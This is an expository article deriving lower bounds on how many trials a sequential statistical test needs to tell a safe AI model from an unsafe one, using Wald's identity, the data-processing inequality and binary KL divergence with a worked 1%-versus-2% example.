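# How many trials it takes to tell a safe AI model from an unsafe one: lower bounds for sequential tests

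## The testing problem: failure rates, errors and when to stop

A sequential safety test runs an AI model on one test input after another, counts the failures, and stops as soon as the results support a verdict of safe or unsafe. It belongs to sequential analysis, the branch of statistics in which the number of observations depends on their results. Clinical researchers, weapons testers and web companies use such methods because clear cases end early and only doubtful ones need many trials. For AI models, the practical question is how few trials a test needs.

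Sequential testing dates from the Second World War. A US Navy captain complained to W. Allen Wallis, director of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, that firing tests ran to full length even when a seasoned officer could see the answer within a few hundred rounds, according to an account quoted in QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman took the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald, who at first expected nothing to come of it. Within two days Wald telephoned to say that he had found tests that could stop early, as Wallis recalls in a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020). The US authorities kept the results secret for a time before Wald published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

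### Trials and failure rates

A trial is one run of the model on one test input, scored 1 if the model fails and 0 if it does not. The tester draws each input independently of the others from a stated distribution, such as all the questions that patients might ask a medical chatbot. The tester also needs a fixed rule for what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), a judge labels every response, and any label other than "safe and coherent" scores 1. According to the paper, its failure rates are particularly sensitive to where the judge draws the line between "safe and coherent" and "non-refusal".

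The failure rate, p, is the probability that a trial drawn from the stated distribution is a failure. It averages over both the random choice of input and the randomness in the model's answer, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Wang (2026), in *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability*, likewise averages over both when defining the reliability of an AI system. The stress-testing paper instead reruns a fixed prompt, which gives a failure rate for that prompt alone. That rate can differ greatly from p. For example, if a model fails half the time on a kind of prompt that makes up 2% of the distribution, those prompts contribute only one percentage point to p.

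The tester cannot observe p directly, only a string of zeros and ones, and a short string is consistent with many failure rates. Suppose that 100 trials produce exactly one failure. That result has a probability of 37% if p is 1% and 27% if p is 2%. It favours the lower rate, but too weakly to justify approving a model.

### Why the test needs two rates

If a model counts as safe when its failure rate is below 2% and unsafe otherwise, no finite test can keep both the chance of passing an unsafe model and the chance of rejecting a safe one small. Suppose a test runs 1,000 trials and passes the model if it fails at most 14 times. A model with a failure rate of exactly 2% passes about 10% of the time. A model at 1.999% is safe, but it also passes about 10% of the time, so the test wrongly rejects roughly nine out of ten such models. Running more trials narrows the range of failure rates where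 this happens but never eliminates it, because the chance of passing changes smoothly with the failure rate.

The standard remedy is to leave a gap between the failure rates that count as safe and those that count as unsafe. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010), a survey of how engineers verify random systems by simulating them, calls this gap an "indifference region", where either verdict is acceptable. A safety test has a safe rate p_s and a higher unsafe rate p_u. It must nearly always pass models at or below p_s and nearly always reject models at or above p_u. The margin is Δ = p_u − p_s. If Δ is zero, the data have the same distribution under both hypotheses, so no number of trials can tell them apart.

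From here on, the running example uses p_s = 1% and p_u = 2%, a margin of one percentage point. If a model's true failure rate is 1.5%, neither verdict counts as an error. With this margin, the 1,000-trial test looks more reasonable. It passes a model with a 2% failure rate about 10% of the time and rejects one with a 1% failure rate about 8% of the time, and more trials would reduce both error rates. Statistics cannot determine p_s and p_u, because choosing them requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

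### Two errors, and who pays for them

A false certification occurs when the test certifies a model whose failure rate is p_u or higher. The public then uses a model whose failure rate, in the running example, is at least twice the safe rate. A false rejection occurs when the test rejects a model whose failure rate is p_s or lower, which causes the developer delay and further work on a model that was already good enough. The tolerated probabilities are α for false certification and β for false rejection.

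Factory inspectors have long divided errors in the same way. SEBoK's *Acceptance Sampling (glossary)*, a systems engineering reference entry, calls passing a bad batch "consumer risk" and failing a good batch "producer risk". The US Department of Agriculture's rules for sampling plans (USDA, 2010) set the producer's risk at a nominal 5%. α and β need not be equal, and where a failure could do serious damage, there is a good case for making α much smaller than β.

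*Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on testing language models with imperfect automatic judges, places the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. It starts from the hypothesis that the model's failure rate is at or above the threshold, and certifies the model only if the data reject this hypothesis. A certificate means only that p is claimed to be below p_u, not that it is as low as p_s, because a model with a failure rate of 1.5% may also earn one.

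An α of 5% means that a model at the unsafe rate would be certified at most 5% of the time. The share of certified models that are unsafe can be higher, because it also depends on which models developers submit. If every submitted model were unsafe, every certified model would be unsafe, however small α was.

### A fixed number of trials, or a stopping rule

The 1,000-trial test fixes its length in advance, which often wastes trials. A model that fails 10% of the time will reach its fifteenth failure after about 150 trials on average. It can no longer pass after that, so the remaining 850 or so trials cannot change the verdict. Legay and Delahaye use the same observation to motivate sequential testing.

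British inspectors of wartime munitions used a similar idea. *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* (Armitage, 2013), an interview with the statistician Peter Armitage, describes how they might judge a large batch of fuses from a sample of about 30. There was a clear advantage in testing a small sample first, giving a verdict at once if the result was clear, and drawing more fuses only if it was not. In a fully sequential test, the tester decides after every trial whether to stop or continue.

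The number of trials is then a random variable, the stopping time N. The natural measure of a test's length is the expected value of N, its average over many repetitions. An individual run can be much longer than this average. For this reason, *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) cites a US military handbook's advice to plan for the maximum allowable test time rather than the expected stopping point.

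### Why repeated checking misleads

In the running example, an ordinary significance test starts from the hypothesis that p is 2% and computes a p-value, the probability of seeing no more failures than the model produced if the hypothesis were true. The tester certifies the model if the p-value is 5% or less. If the tester runs the test once, after a number of trials chosen in advance, it wrongly certifies a 2% model at most 5% of the time. This guarantee does not cover repeating the test after every trial.

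If the tester checks after every trial and stops at the first pass, a 2% model's overall chance of passing exceeds the 5% limit, even though each check on its own keeps to it. The model can first pass at trial 149, if it has had no failures, which happens with probability 4.9%. If it has failed by then, it can still pass at trial 236 with one failure in total, or at trial 313 with two. Its overall chance of passing is 7.5% by trial 236 and 9.3% by trial 313, and it keeps rising with further checks.

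In calculations that Armitage and his colleagues published in 1969, reported in the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, the error rate of a nominal 5% test rises to 14.2% after five equally spaced looks at the data, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. Those figures apply to measurements on a continuous scale. The error rate rises more slowly for yes/no data, such as safety trials scored 0 or 1, because counts move in whole steps and a single check usually has an error rate below the nominal 5%. A table in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives 10.7% after 20 matched pairs and 22.7%, more than four times the nominal rate, after 100.

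Repeated checking also inflates error rates in modern practice. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates survey experiments in which the attribute under study has no effect, with a check after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th. By the end, the conventional test had reported a false effect in about 35% of simulations. According to *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016), the error rate rises to 100% as monitoring continues without limit. A developer who checked after every trial and could keep testing indefinitely would eventually obtain a pass for a model with a failure rate of exactly 2%.

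One solution is to use a stricter threshold at each look. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount McPherson's finding that ten looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings the total back to 5%. This works if the tester commits to the number and timing of looks beforehand. A more flexible solution is to control the error rate over all possible stopping times at once, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) does for online experiments. In the conjoint simulations, a test of this type kept its false-positive rate below 5% through all the checks. Testers can therefore look at the data often, as long as the threshold is designed for repeated looks.

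### How much one trial can tell

A sequential test needs a running score that it can update after every trial. The usual choice is the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each outcome is under the two failure rates:

$$L_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{\text{probability of outcome } i \text{ if } p = p_u}{\text{probability of outcome } i \text{ if } p = p_s}$$

The score starts at zero. Positive values are evidence that the model is unsafe, and negative values that it is safe. The score is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Wald's sequential probability ratio test stops when the score crosses an upper or lower limit.

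With p_s = 1% and p_u = 2%, only two step sizes are possible. A failure is twice as probable under the unsafe rate, so it adds ln(0.02/0.01) = ln 2 = 0.693, a step towards "unsafe". A clean trial has probability 0.98 under the unsafe rate and 0.99 under the safe rate, so it adds ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.0102, a step towards "safe". It therefore takes about 68 clean trials to offset one failure.

For the earlier result of one failure in 100 trials, the score is 0.693 − 99 × 0.01015 = −0.312. Since e^0.312 ≈ 1.37, the data are about 1.37 times as probable under the safe rate as under the unsafe one, which is the ratio of 37% to 27%.

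The pace at which evidence builds up on average is the binary Kullback-Leibler divergence, or binary KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{kl}(x, y) = x \ln \frac{x}{y} + (1 - x) \ln \frac{1 - x}{1 - y}$$

Here x is the true probability of a failure and y is the rival probability that the data should count against. The formula averages the evidence from a failure and from a clean trial, weighting each by how often it happens. It gives zero when x equals y, because no trial then changes the score, which is why the test needs a gap between the two rates.

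Suppose the model's true failure rate is 1%. Then 100 trials contain, on average, one failure and 99 clean trials. The clean trials add 1.005 nats of evidence for "safe" and the failure subtracts 0.693, which leaves 0.312 nats per 100 trials. So kl(0.01, 0.02) = 0.00312 nats per trial.

If the model fails 2% of the time, 100 trials contain two failures and 98 clean trials on average. The failures add 1.386 nats of evidence that the model is unsafe, and the clean trials subtract 0.995. The net gain is 0.391 nats per 100 trials, so kl(0.02, 0.01) = 0.00391 nats per trial. Because the divergence is asymmetric, evidence against an unsafe model accumulates about 25% faster than evidence in favour of a safe one, so the expected length of a test can depend on whether the model is safe or unsafe.

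Both numbers are tiny compared with the random variation in a single trial. For a model at the safe rate, the standard deviation of a step (the typical size of its scatter) is about 0.070 nats, roughly 22 times the average step. The drift grows in proportion to the number of trials, while the scatter grows only with the square root of that number, so the drift equals the scatter after about 500 trials. How many more trials a test needs depends on α and β, and there is a minimum that no stopping rule can beat.

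## Why every test needs a minimum number of trials

In the running example, each trial on a safe model yields 0.00312 nats of evidence on average. Any test that keeps its error rates within α and β, whatever its stopping rule, needs a certain total of evidence. Dividing that total by the average yield per trial gives a lower bound on the expected number of trials.

Let E_s[N] be the expected number of trials when the model's failure rate is p_s, and E_u[N] the expected number when it is p_u. The floors are

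$$E_s[N] \ge \frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\ \alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(p_s,\ p_u)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad E_u[N] \ge \frac{\mathrm{kl}(\alpha,\ 1-\beta)}{\mathrm{kl}(p_u,\ p_s)}$$

The binary KL divergence appears in both the numerator and the denominator, with different probabilities. The test must certify a safe model with probability at least 1 − β and an unsafe one with probability at most α. The numerator compares these two limits, so it measures how differently the test must treat the two models. The denominator compares p_s and p_u, the probabilities that a single trial fails for the safe and unsafe models, so it measures how differently the models behave in one trial.

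The proof uses two tools, Wald's identity and the data-processing inequality, and then divides one result by the other.

### Wald's identity: evidence keeps pace with the number of trials

Wald's identity, published in 1944, applies to a sum with a random number of terms, such as the score of a sequential test when it stops. The expected sum equals the expected number of terms multiplied by the expected size of one term.

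The expected final score equals the average number of trials times the average step, whether the test has a fixed length or the tester watches the score and decides when to stop. Choosing when to stop therefore can't increase the average evidence per trial. Suppose a tester stops at the first failure. Every run then ends with a step of 0.693 towards "unsafe", but a model with a failure rate of 1% takes 100 trials on average to produce its first failure, and the 99 clean trials that come before it on average move the score 1.005 towards "safe". The expected final score is −0.312, which is 100 times the average step of −0.00312.

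The reason is that the tester decides whether to run trial n after seeing only the first n − 1 outcomes. The outcome of trial n is independent of those, so its average step is the same whether or not the earlier results looked good. Trial n takes place with probability P(N ≥ n), and adding up the contributions of all possible trials gives

$$E[L_N] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} P(N \ge n) \times E[\text{one step}] = E[N] \times E[\text{one step}]$$

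because the probabilities P(N ≥ n) add up to the expected value of N.

The identity fails if the tester can look at a trial before deciding whether it counts. Suppose a developer stops at the first failure and then deletes it from the record. The record then contains an average of 99 trials, all clean, which give 1.005 nats of evidence in favour of "safe". With nothing deleted, 99 trials on the same model would give about 0.309 nats.

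The score L counts evidence for "unsafe" as positive, so the evidence for "safe" is −L. For a safe model, Wald's identity therefore reads

$$E_s[-L_N] = E_s[N] \times \mathrm{kl}(p_s, p_u)$$

### The data-processing inequality: a verdict holds no more than the record

The tester computes the verdict from the record of outcomes. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, no computation on data can make two hypotheses easier to tell apart than they were from the data itself. The divergence between the verdicts on a safe and an unsafe model is therefore at most the divergence between their full records.

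On a safe model, the 1,000-trial test from the previous section loses about 1.3 nats. Its record holds 1,000 × 0.00312 = 3.12 nats. The test certifies about 92% of models at the safe rate and about 10% at the unsafe rate, and the divergence between those two probabilities is only about 1.8 nats. The rest is lost because the test gives the same verdict after 3 failures as after 14, although 3 failures are much stronger evidence of safety.

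*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) gives a short proof of the inequality for sequential tests in an appendix. Let C be the event that the test certifies the model, and let P_s(C) and P_u(C) be the probabilities of C under the two failure rates.

The proof starts with a change of measure, which means computing a probability under one failure rate from the probabilities under the other. Any particular record of outcomes is e^L times as probable under the unsafe rate as under the safe rate, since that is how the log-likelihood ratio is defined. Adding up all the records that lead to a certificate gives

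$$P_u(C) = P_s(C) \times E_s\!\left[e^{L_N} \mid C\right]$$

The last factor is the average of e^L over the runs in which a safe model gets its certificate. Jensen's inequality gives a lower limit for it. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, the average of several exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of their average. For instance, e⁰ and e² average 4.19, while e¹ is only 2.72. Replacing the average of e^L by the exponential of the average L and rearranging gives

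$$E_s[-L_N \mid C] \ \ge\ \ln \frac{P_s(C)}{P_u(C)}$$

If both error rates are 5%, the test certifies a safe model with probability 95% and an unsafe one with probability 5%, a ratio of 19. The runs that certify a safe model must therefore contain, on average, at least ln 19 = 2.94 nats of evidence for "safe".

The same argument applies to the 5% of runs in which the test wrongly rejects the safe model. There the evidence for "safe" is at least ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 nats on average. The negative sign means that the record may mislead the test in these runs, but only up to a limit. Weighting the two kinds of run by their frequency gives 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65 nats, which is kl(0.95, 0.05). For general error rates, the same weighted sum gives

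$$E_s[-L_N] \ \ge\ \mathrm{kl}\big(P_s(C),\ P_u(C)\big)$$

### Dividing the evidence needed by the evidence per trial

Wald's identity and the inequality describe the same quantity, the expected evidence at stopping. Putting them together gives

$$E_s[N] \times \mathrm{kl}(p_s, p_u) \ \ge\ \mathrm{kl}\big(P_s(C),\ P_u(C)\big) \ \ge\ \mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\ \alpha)$$

The final inequality holds because the test must certify a safe model with probability at least 1 − β and an unsafe one with probability at most α. The divergence between two probabilities grows as they move apart, so it is smallest when these probabilities are exactly 1 − β and α. Dividing by kl(p_s, p_u) gives the lower bound for a safe model. Swapping the roles of the two failure rates throughout gives the lower bound for an unsafe model.

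If both tolerated errors are 5%, the numerator is 2.65 nats for both safe and unsafe models. The lower bound is then 2.65/0.00312, or about 850 trials, for a safe model and 2.65/0.00391, or about 677, for an unsafe one. At the looser error rates of the 1,000-trial test, the bounds are about 580 and 490, so stopping early could save at most about half of that test's trials on models at the safe and unsafe rates.

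### Unbounded tests and other conditions

Wald's identity requires the expected number of trials to be finite. A gambler who bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin and stops when one dollar ahead is certain to stop eventually. The expected winnings are one dollar, even though each bet has an expected gain of zero. The identity does not apply because the expected number of bets is infinite.

A sequential test may have no upper limit on its length, so the proof has to deal with this possibility. The usual method is to cut the test off at some trial m and count how often it has issued a certificate by then. Let C_m be the event that it has. The cut-off test runs for min(N, m) trials, which is never more than m, so Wald's identity certainly holds. The argument above then gives

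$$E_s[\min(N, m)] \times \mathrm{kl}(p_s, p_u) \ \ge\ \mathrm{kl}\big(P_s(C_m),\ P_u(C_m)\big)$$

As m increases, the expected length of the cut-off test rises to E_s[N], and the two probabilities on the right approach those of the full test. The bound therefore holds for the full test too. If E_s[N] is infinite, the bound holds automatically, because an infinite average exceeds any finite number.

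Kaufmann and colleagues assume that the test stops with probability 1. The cut-off argument also covers tests that may run forever on an unsafe model, such as one that never rejects and continues until it can certify, so the lower bound for a safe model applies to them too.

The formula also requires 1 − β to be larger than α. Suppose a regulator tolerated each error up to 60% of the time. A tester could then toss a fair coin and certify on heads, making each error 50% of the time without running any trials. The formula would still give a positive minimum, kl(0.4, 0.6) divided by the yield per trial, which would be wrong. No serious safety test comes near violating this condition, which only requires that a safe model be more likely to pass than an unsafe one.

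Both failure rates must also lie strictly between 0 and 1. If p_s were zero, a single failure would rule out the safe rate. The divergence kl(p_u, 0) would be infinite, and the lower bound on the number of trials for an unsafe model would be zero, which is true but uninformative.

The test may make random choices of its own, but these have the same probabilities whether the model is safe or unsafe, so they cancel out of the log-likelihood ratio and add no evidence.

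### Why certifying can cost more than detecting

When the two error rates are equal, the floor for a safe model is about 25% higher than for an unsafe one, entirely because evidence accumulates more slowly on the safe model. The gap is much larger when the error rates differ. The table gives the floors for several values of α and β, calculated from the formulas above with p_s = 1% and p_u = 2%.

| False certification α | False rejection β | Floor on a safe model | Floor on an unsafe model |
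|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 850 | 677 |
| 5% | 10% | 762 | 510 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1,889 | 586 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 735 | 1,506 |

A regulator who cares most about keeping unsafe models off the market might choose α = 0.1% and β = 10%. A certificate must then be at least 900 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one (90% against 0.1%), so runs that end in a certificate need ln 900 = 6.80 nats of evidence on average. A rejection must be only about 10 times as probable for an unsafe model as for a safe one (99.9% against 10%), which takes 2.30 nats. After allowing for runs that end in the wrong verdict, the numerators are 5.89 nats for a safe model and 2.29 for an unsafe one, which give minimums of about 1,890 and 586 trials.

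So the minimum number of trials needed to certify a safe model depends mainly on α, and the minimum needed to detect an unsafe one depends mainly on β. The second and third rows of the table show that reducing α fiftyfold, with β unchanged, multiplies the minimum for a safe model by about 2.5 but raises the minimum for an unsafe model by only 15%. In the bottom row, the values of α and β are swapped, and detecting an unsafe model has the higher minimum.

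A stricter α therefore mostly means more trials for developers whose models are safe. An unsafe model can still fail quickly, because rejecting it takes little evidence. The number of extra trials grows slowly as α shrinks, since the numerator depends on the logarithm of α. With β at 10%, each further tenfold reduction in α adds about 660 trials to the minimum for a safe model.

At the other extreme, setting β to zero requires a test to certify every safe model eventually. The floor on a safe model is then ln(1/α) divided by kl(p_s, p_u), or about 960 trials when α is 5%, only 110 more than with β at 5%. But the floor on an unsafe model becomes infinite, because a test that must never reject a safe model cannot reject any model while a safe failure rate remains possible.

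### The floor limits the average, not each run

A single run can be far shorter than the floor, and a test can even skip the trials in some runs and still stay within its error limits. Suppose each error rate may be at most 5%, and in 5% of cases the tester runs no trials and tosses a fair coin for the verdict. Those verdicts are wrong half the time, which adds 2.5 percentage points to each error rate. In the other 95% of cases, the tester runs a stricter test with error rates of about 2.6%, which brings the overall error rates to 5%.

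No one should run such a test, but it meets the definition, so there can be no minimum for individual runs. The bound still applies to the average number of trials. The coin tosses raise the lower bound on that average for a safe model from 850 to 1,040, because the stricter test needs so much more evidence.

A test that always runs exactly 850 trials can still have error rates above 5%. If it certifies models with at most 12 failures, it will reject about 9% of models at the safe rate and certify about 13% at the unsafe rate. The minimum of 850 applies to the average length of a test that stops early when the evidence is clear and continues when it is not, which a fixed-length test cannot do.

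The bound applies to a wide range of stopping rules. *Non-Asymptotic Sequential Tests for Overlapping Hypotheses* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2019) defines a sequential test as a stopping rule and a decision rule that use only the data observed so far. This definition includes checking after every trial, checking in batches of 100, and following a rule that an optimiser has tuned on past models. The bound applies even if the tester knows in advance that the failure rate is either exactly 1% or exactly 2%. A tester without that knowledge has a harder problem and cannot average fewer trials at both rates with the same error probabilities.

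But the figures of 850 and 677 apply only to models that fail at exactly those two rates. A model that fails 0.1% of the time produces evidence against the unsafe rate about five times as fast as one that fails 1% of the time, so its floor is only about 164 trials. For a model that fails 10% of the time, the floor is about 18. These figures assume errors of 5% and come from the same argument, with the model's actual failure rate in place of p_s or p_u.

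### From Wald's tests to multi-armed bandits

The lower bound for two fixed failure rates goes back to Wald's 1945 paper on sequential tests. The bound alone doesn't identify the best test, because it may be too low for any test to reach. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with equal or lower error probabilities needs fewer trials on average than Wald's test under either hypothesis. Kaufmann and colleagues date this result to Wald's 1945 paper, but Wald and Wolfowitz say it had only been conjectured before their proof. The lower bound still has the advantage of a simple formula that a tester can compute before designing a test.

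Hoeffding (1953), in *A Lower Bound for the Average Sample Number of a Sequential Test*, derived a lower bound on the average number of trials needed by any sequential test that meets the usual conditions on its errors.

Seven years later, Hoeffding's *Lower Bounds for the Expected Sample Size and the Average Risk* (1960) limited a test's error probabilities at two parameter values and gave lower bounds on the expected number of trials when the true value is a third. Some of these bounds are attainable, or nearly so, in certain cases where the third value lies between the other two. Such intermediate values, like the 1.5% failure rate in the running example, matter a good deal for safety testing.

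A model with a rate of 1.5% still takes many trials to test, even though no verdict on it counts as an error. The tester does not know the rate, so the test must stay within its error limits at 1% and 2%. Suppose it certifies a 1.5% model with probability q. If q is high, the test treats this model very differently from one at 2%, so by the argument above it needs enough evidence to separate 1.5% from 2%. If q is low, it must instead separate 1.5% from 1%. The evidence required is smallest when q is about 44%. Even then, the test must average at least 935 trials on a 1.5% model when both error limits are 5%, a higher minimum than at 1% or 2%.

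The proof is less direct for such models because the test's requirements do not determine q. Garivier and Kaufmann faced a similar problem in studying how to pick one of several nearly equal options. Because more than one answer can be correct, they could not argue directly from the probability of a single answer, and they found the number of trials needed only in the limit of very small error probabilities.

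The modern form of the bound comes from research on multi-armed bandits. These are problems in which an experimenter chooses at each step which of several random sources, or arms, to sample, as a gambler might choose among slot machines. Kaufmann and colleagues wanted to know how many samples it takes to find the best arms. Their change-of-measure lemma compares two possible descriptions of the arms, ν and ν′, and any event C that the experimenter can decide from the data at stopping:

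$$\sum_{a} E_\nu[N_a] \times \mathrm{KL}(\nu_a, \nu'_a) \ \ge\ \mathrm{kl}\big(P_\nu(C),\ P_{\nu'}(C)\big)$$

Here N_a is the number of samples from arm a, and KL is the general form of the divergence, which also covers outcomes other than yes or no. Each arm contributes evidence in proportion to how often the experimenter samples it. With a single arm that returns either a failure or a clean trial, the lemma reduces to the inequality that gives the minimum number of trials for a safety test. The general lemma also lets the experimenter choose the next arm based on earlier results, and Kaufmann and colleagues use it to rederive a classic lower bound on bandit algorithms in about a page.

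They also give a convenient estimate for the case in which both errors equal δ:

$$\mathrm{kl}(\delta, 1-\delta) \ \ge\ \ln \frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$$

The estimate ln(1/(2.4δ)) makes it easy to see that the required number of trials grows logarithmically as δ shrinks, but it is weaker than the exact bound. At δ = 5%, it gives 2.12 nats instead of 2.65, which lowers the minimum number of trials for a safe model from 850 to about 680. The constant is as large as 2.4 only because the estimate has to hold for every δ, including values near 0.3 that no safety test would use. Kaufmann and colleagues note that it can be tightened for small δ, where the exact numerator is close to ln(1/δ). A tester who has chosen specific error rates can compute the exact divergence instead.

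Another common shortcut uses Pinsker's inequality to replace kl(x, y) with 2(x − y)², which weakens the bound much more. This replacement never exceeds 2, however small the errors are. With α = 0.1% and β = 10%, it lowers the floor for a safe model from 1,890 trials to about 518. Kaufmann and colleagues warn against this weaker form because their events have probabilities very close to 0 or 1, where the squared difference misses most of the divergence.

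*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses the ratio of divergences to bound the time needed to certify a rule for releasing a language model's answers.

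## Why halving the margin takes about four times the trials

Narrowing the margin between safe and unsafe models changes only the denominator of the floor, the evidence per trial kl(p_s, p_u). Suppose a regulator wants the test in the running example to pass models with a higher failure rate, and raises p_s from 1% to 1.5% while keeping p_u at 2%. The margin halves from one percentage point to half a point, and the evidence per trial falls from 0.00312 to 0.00070 nats. With both error rates at 5%, the floor rises from about 850 trials to about 3,800.

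Halving the margin takes about four times the trials because the margin affects the evidence in two ways. First, it determines how much each outcome counts. Raising p_s to 1.5% cuts the step for a failure from 0.693 to 0.288 and the step for a clean trial from 0.0102 to 0.0051. Second, it determines how often the unsafe model produces an extra failure, which is once per 100 trials with a margin of one point and once per 200 with half a point.

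The two effects multiply. The sum of the two divergences is exactly

$$\mathrm{kl}(p_s, p_u) + \mathrm{kl}(p_u, p_s) = \Delta \times \ln \frac{p_u (1 - p_s)}{p_s (1 - p_u)}$$

The left side is the gap between the average step on an unsafe model and the average step on a safe one. The logarithm on the right is the difference between the step for a failure and the step for a clean trial. For small margins this difference is roughly proportional to Δ, so the product shrinks roughly as Δ².

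### Expanding the divergence

The same law holds for each divergence separately. To see this, keep the true failure rate at p and move the rival rate t away from it. Differentiating the formula for the binary KL divergence gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\, \mathrm{kl}(p, t) = \frac{t - p}{t (1 - t)}$$

The divergence is never negative and equals zero when the rates t and p are equal, so the curve has its minimum there and its slope is zero. A small difference between the rates barely changes the divergence from zero.

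Now set t = p + Δ and expand in powers of Δ. The constant term is zero because the divergence is zero at equal rates, and the term in Δ is zero because the slope is. The second derivative at t = p is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the first term that survives is

$$\mathrm{kl}(p, p + \Delta) \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{2 p (1 - p)}$$

The divergence falls as the square of the margin. The number of trials is a fixed amount of evidence divided by the divergence, so it rises as the inverse square:

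$$E_s[N] \ \gtrsim\ \frac{2 p (1 - p)}{\Delta^2} \times \mathrm{kl}(1 - \beta,\ \alpha)$$

*Information Gap and Feasibility-Aware Inference in Binomial Logistic Mixtures* (2026) proves a more general version, in which both rates lie near a third rate q. The divergence is the squared difference between the two rates, divided by 2q(1 − q), plus an error that shrinks like the cube of their distances from q. The constant in that error grows without limit as q approaches zero, so the square law is least reliable for very rare failures, which often matter most in safety testing.

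### The role of the variance

The variance of a single trial is p(1 − p). It is largest, at 0.25, when a model fails half the time, and only about 0.01 when it fails 1% of the time. When failures are rare, the number of failures varies less by chance, so a few extra failures are easier to detect than when failures are common.

A margin of half a point takes far more trials to detect when the rates being compared are near 50% than when they are near zero. With both error rates at 5%, telling 1.5% from 2% takes at least 3,800 trials, while telling 49.5% from 50% takes at least 53,000.

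Statisticians call the reciprocal, 1/(p(1 − p)), the Fisher information of a trial. It measures how sharply the probabilities of the outcomes respond to a small change in p. The divergence is half the Fisher information times Δ². The Fisher information also determines how precisely a tester can estimate a failure rate. After n trials the estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many trials, which is the familiar version of the same law.

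Since the floor grows only logarithmically as the tolerated errors shrink, Wang concludes that it takes fewer extra trials to gain confidence than to distinguish rates that are closer together. In the running example, cutting both errors from 5% to 0.5% doubles the floor, to about 1,680 trials. Halving the margin instead requires 3,800 trials, which at the original margin would be enough in principle to cut both errors to about 1 in 140,000.

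### Why the factor is 4.5 and not 4

The approximation uses a single rate p, but the test compares two. When the two rates are close together, it makes little difference which one goes into the formula. In the running example, the formula gives about 525 trials with p = 1% and about 1,040, almost twice as many, with p = 2%. The exact floor is 850.

Adding up the slope between the two rates gives an exact expression that shows which variance to use:

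$$\mathrm{kl}(p_s, p_u) = \int_{p_s}^{p_u} \frac{t - p_s}{t (1 - t)}\, dt$$

This is a weighted average of 1/(t(1 − t)) over the rates between p_s and p_u, multiplied by Δ²/2. The factor t − p_s gives more weight to rates near p_u, so the weighted mean rate is two thirds of the way from p_s to p_u. For 1% against 2%, that rate is 1.67%, and putting it into the square formula gives 869 trials, within about 2% of the exact answer.

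Raising p_s to 1.5% moves the two-thirds point from 1.67% to 1.83%, where the variance is about a tenth higher. Halving the margin multiplies the number of trials by 4, and the higher variance brings that factor to about 4.4. The remaining error in the approximation accounts for the rest.

The increase in the floor depends on how the tester halves the margin. If p_s stays at 1% and p_u falls to 1.5%, the variance also falls, so the floor rises only to about 2,770 trials, a factor of 3.3. The factor approaches 4 as the margin becomes small compared with the rates. Halving the margin again, from 1.5% against 2% to 1.75% against 2%, raises the floor from 3,800 to about 15,900, a factor of 4.2.

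The floor rises more steeply for unsafe models. Moving p_s from 1% to 1.5% raises it from 677 to about 3,460 trials, a factor of 5.1. The increase is steeper because the weights for unsafe models are larger near p_s, the rate that moved. The gap between the two floors therefore shrinks from about 25% at the original margin to 10% at half that margin.

The same law helps the developer, because widening the margin quickly reduces the number of trials needed. Khosravi and Huo describe a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of a chatbot's released answers to fail an automatic check. Answers are released based on a confidence score. If 4% of the released answers fail, certifying that the rate is below 5% takes at least 2,350 answers with both error rates at 5%. If a better score brings the failure rate down to 3%, the minimum drops to about 540. Khosravi and Huo say that widening the margin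 is the only way the operator can speed up certification. This is fair in their setting, where the contract fixes the limit and the number of trials the method needs already scales with the margin as well as possible.

### Bounds that lose the constant

Papers on testing often replace the exact divergence with simpler bounds. Two common ones are

$$2 \Delta^2 \ \le\ \mathrm{kl}(p_s, p_u) \ \le\ \frac{\Delta^2}{p_u (1 - p_u)}$$

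The lower bound is Pinsker's inequality again, now applied to the failure rates instead of the error probabilities. *Dynamics and Inference for Voter Model Processes* (2022) states the inequality for two yes/no distributions. The upper bound is the chi-square divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. It holds because ln u is never more than u − 1, which lets us replace an average of logarithms with a squared difference. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it to prove minimum sample sizes.

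In the running example, Pinsker's lower bound is 0.0002, the exact value is 0.00312 and the chi-square upper bound is 0.0051. The chi-square bound is about 1.6 times too high. Pinsker's bound is nearly 16 times too low because 2Δ² is what the square formula gives when p is one half, which in effect amounts to assuming that every trial is as noisy as a coin toss.

The two bounds also have different uses. Overestimating the divergence makes the number of trials too low, so the chi-square bound gives a valid but weak minimum of 519 trials. Pinsker's bound gives 13,250, which is an upper limit on the floor. Using that figure as the number of trials a test must run would overstate the requirement by a factor of nearly 16, though 13,250 would be about right for telling 49% from 50%.

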